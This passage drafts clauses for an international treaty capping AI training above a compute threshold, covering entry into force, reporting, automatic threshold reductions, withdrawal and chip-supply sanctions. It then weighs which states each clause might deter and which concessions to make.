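The author drafted these clauses for a treaty that caps training above a compute threshold:

> 1. **Entry into force.** This treaty enters into force 30 days after the United States, China and three other states have ratified it. If this has not happened within a year of the first signature, the states that have ratified may agree to bring it into force among themselves.
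> 2. **Early start.** From the day it signs, each state reports AI incidents and registers its large computing clusters, as far as its laws allow.
> 3. **Adjustment.** The compute threshold falls by a quarter every three months. A two-thirds vote that includes the United States and China, if they are members, may change or stop the reductions. The decision binds every member after 30 days.
> 4. **Withdrawal.** A member may leave on six months' notice, or on one month's notice if the inspectors confirm that a non-member has exceeded the threshold. A suspended notice lapses. No withdrawal takes effect while the member is refusing an inspection. Chips that other members supplied under the treaty stay open to inspection afterwards.
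> 5. **Violation.** If the inspectors report a breach and the member does not end it within 14 days, the other members stop supplying it with AI chips, chipmaking equipment and maintenance. They resume when the inspectors confirm that the breach has ended, or when two thirds of them vote to do so. This treaty does not authorise force.

Reductions of a quarter every three months lower the threshold about threefold each year (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), which roughly matches the progress of algorithms.

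Each of these clauses would cost the treaty some potential members.

| Stronger term | What it prevents | Who might refuse to join |
|---|---|---|
| A way to start without every named state | A permanent veto like those over the test ban | States that don't want limits while the United States or China has none |
| Duties from signature | Years without any reporting | The United States, if senators see it as a way around their vote |
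| Automatic reductions | A threshold that goes out of date | States that won't accept limits their parliaments haven't approved, and those that fear falling further behind |
| Six months' notice and continuing inspections | A sudden exit with chips that others supplied | The United States and China, which both want to be free to react to a surprise |
| An automatic supply cut | A breach that nobody answers | States that depend on imported chips, and those whose companies would lose the sales |

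If Washington and Beijing rejected the whole set, the drafters could first shorten the notice period. Cutting it from six months to four would reduce the other members' warning by only two months, and Finke's argument gives both governments a reason to prefer the shorter period. Dropping the automatic supply cut would be a worse concession, because a member that broke the cap could wait while the others debated how to respond, and a large training run can be over in a month.
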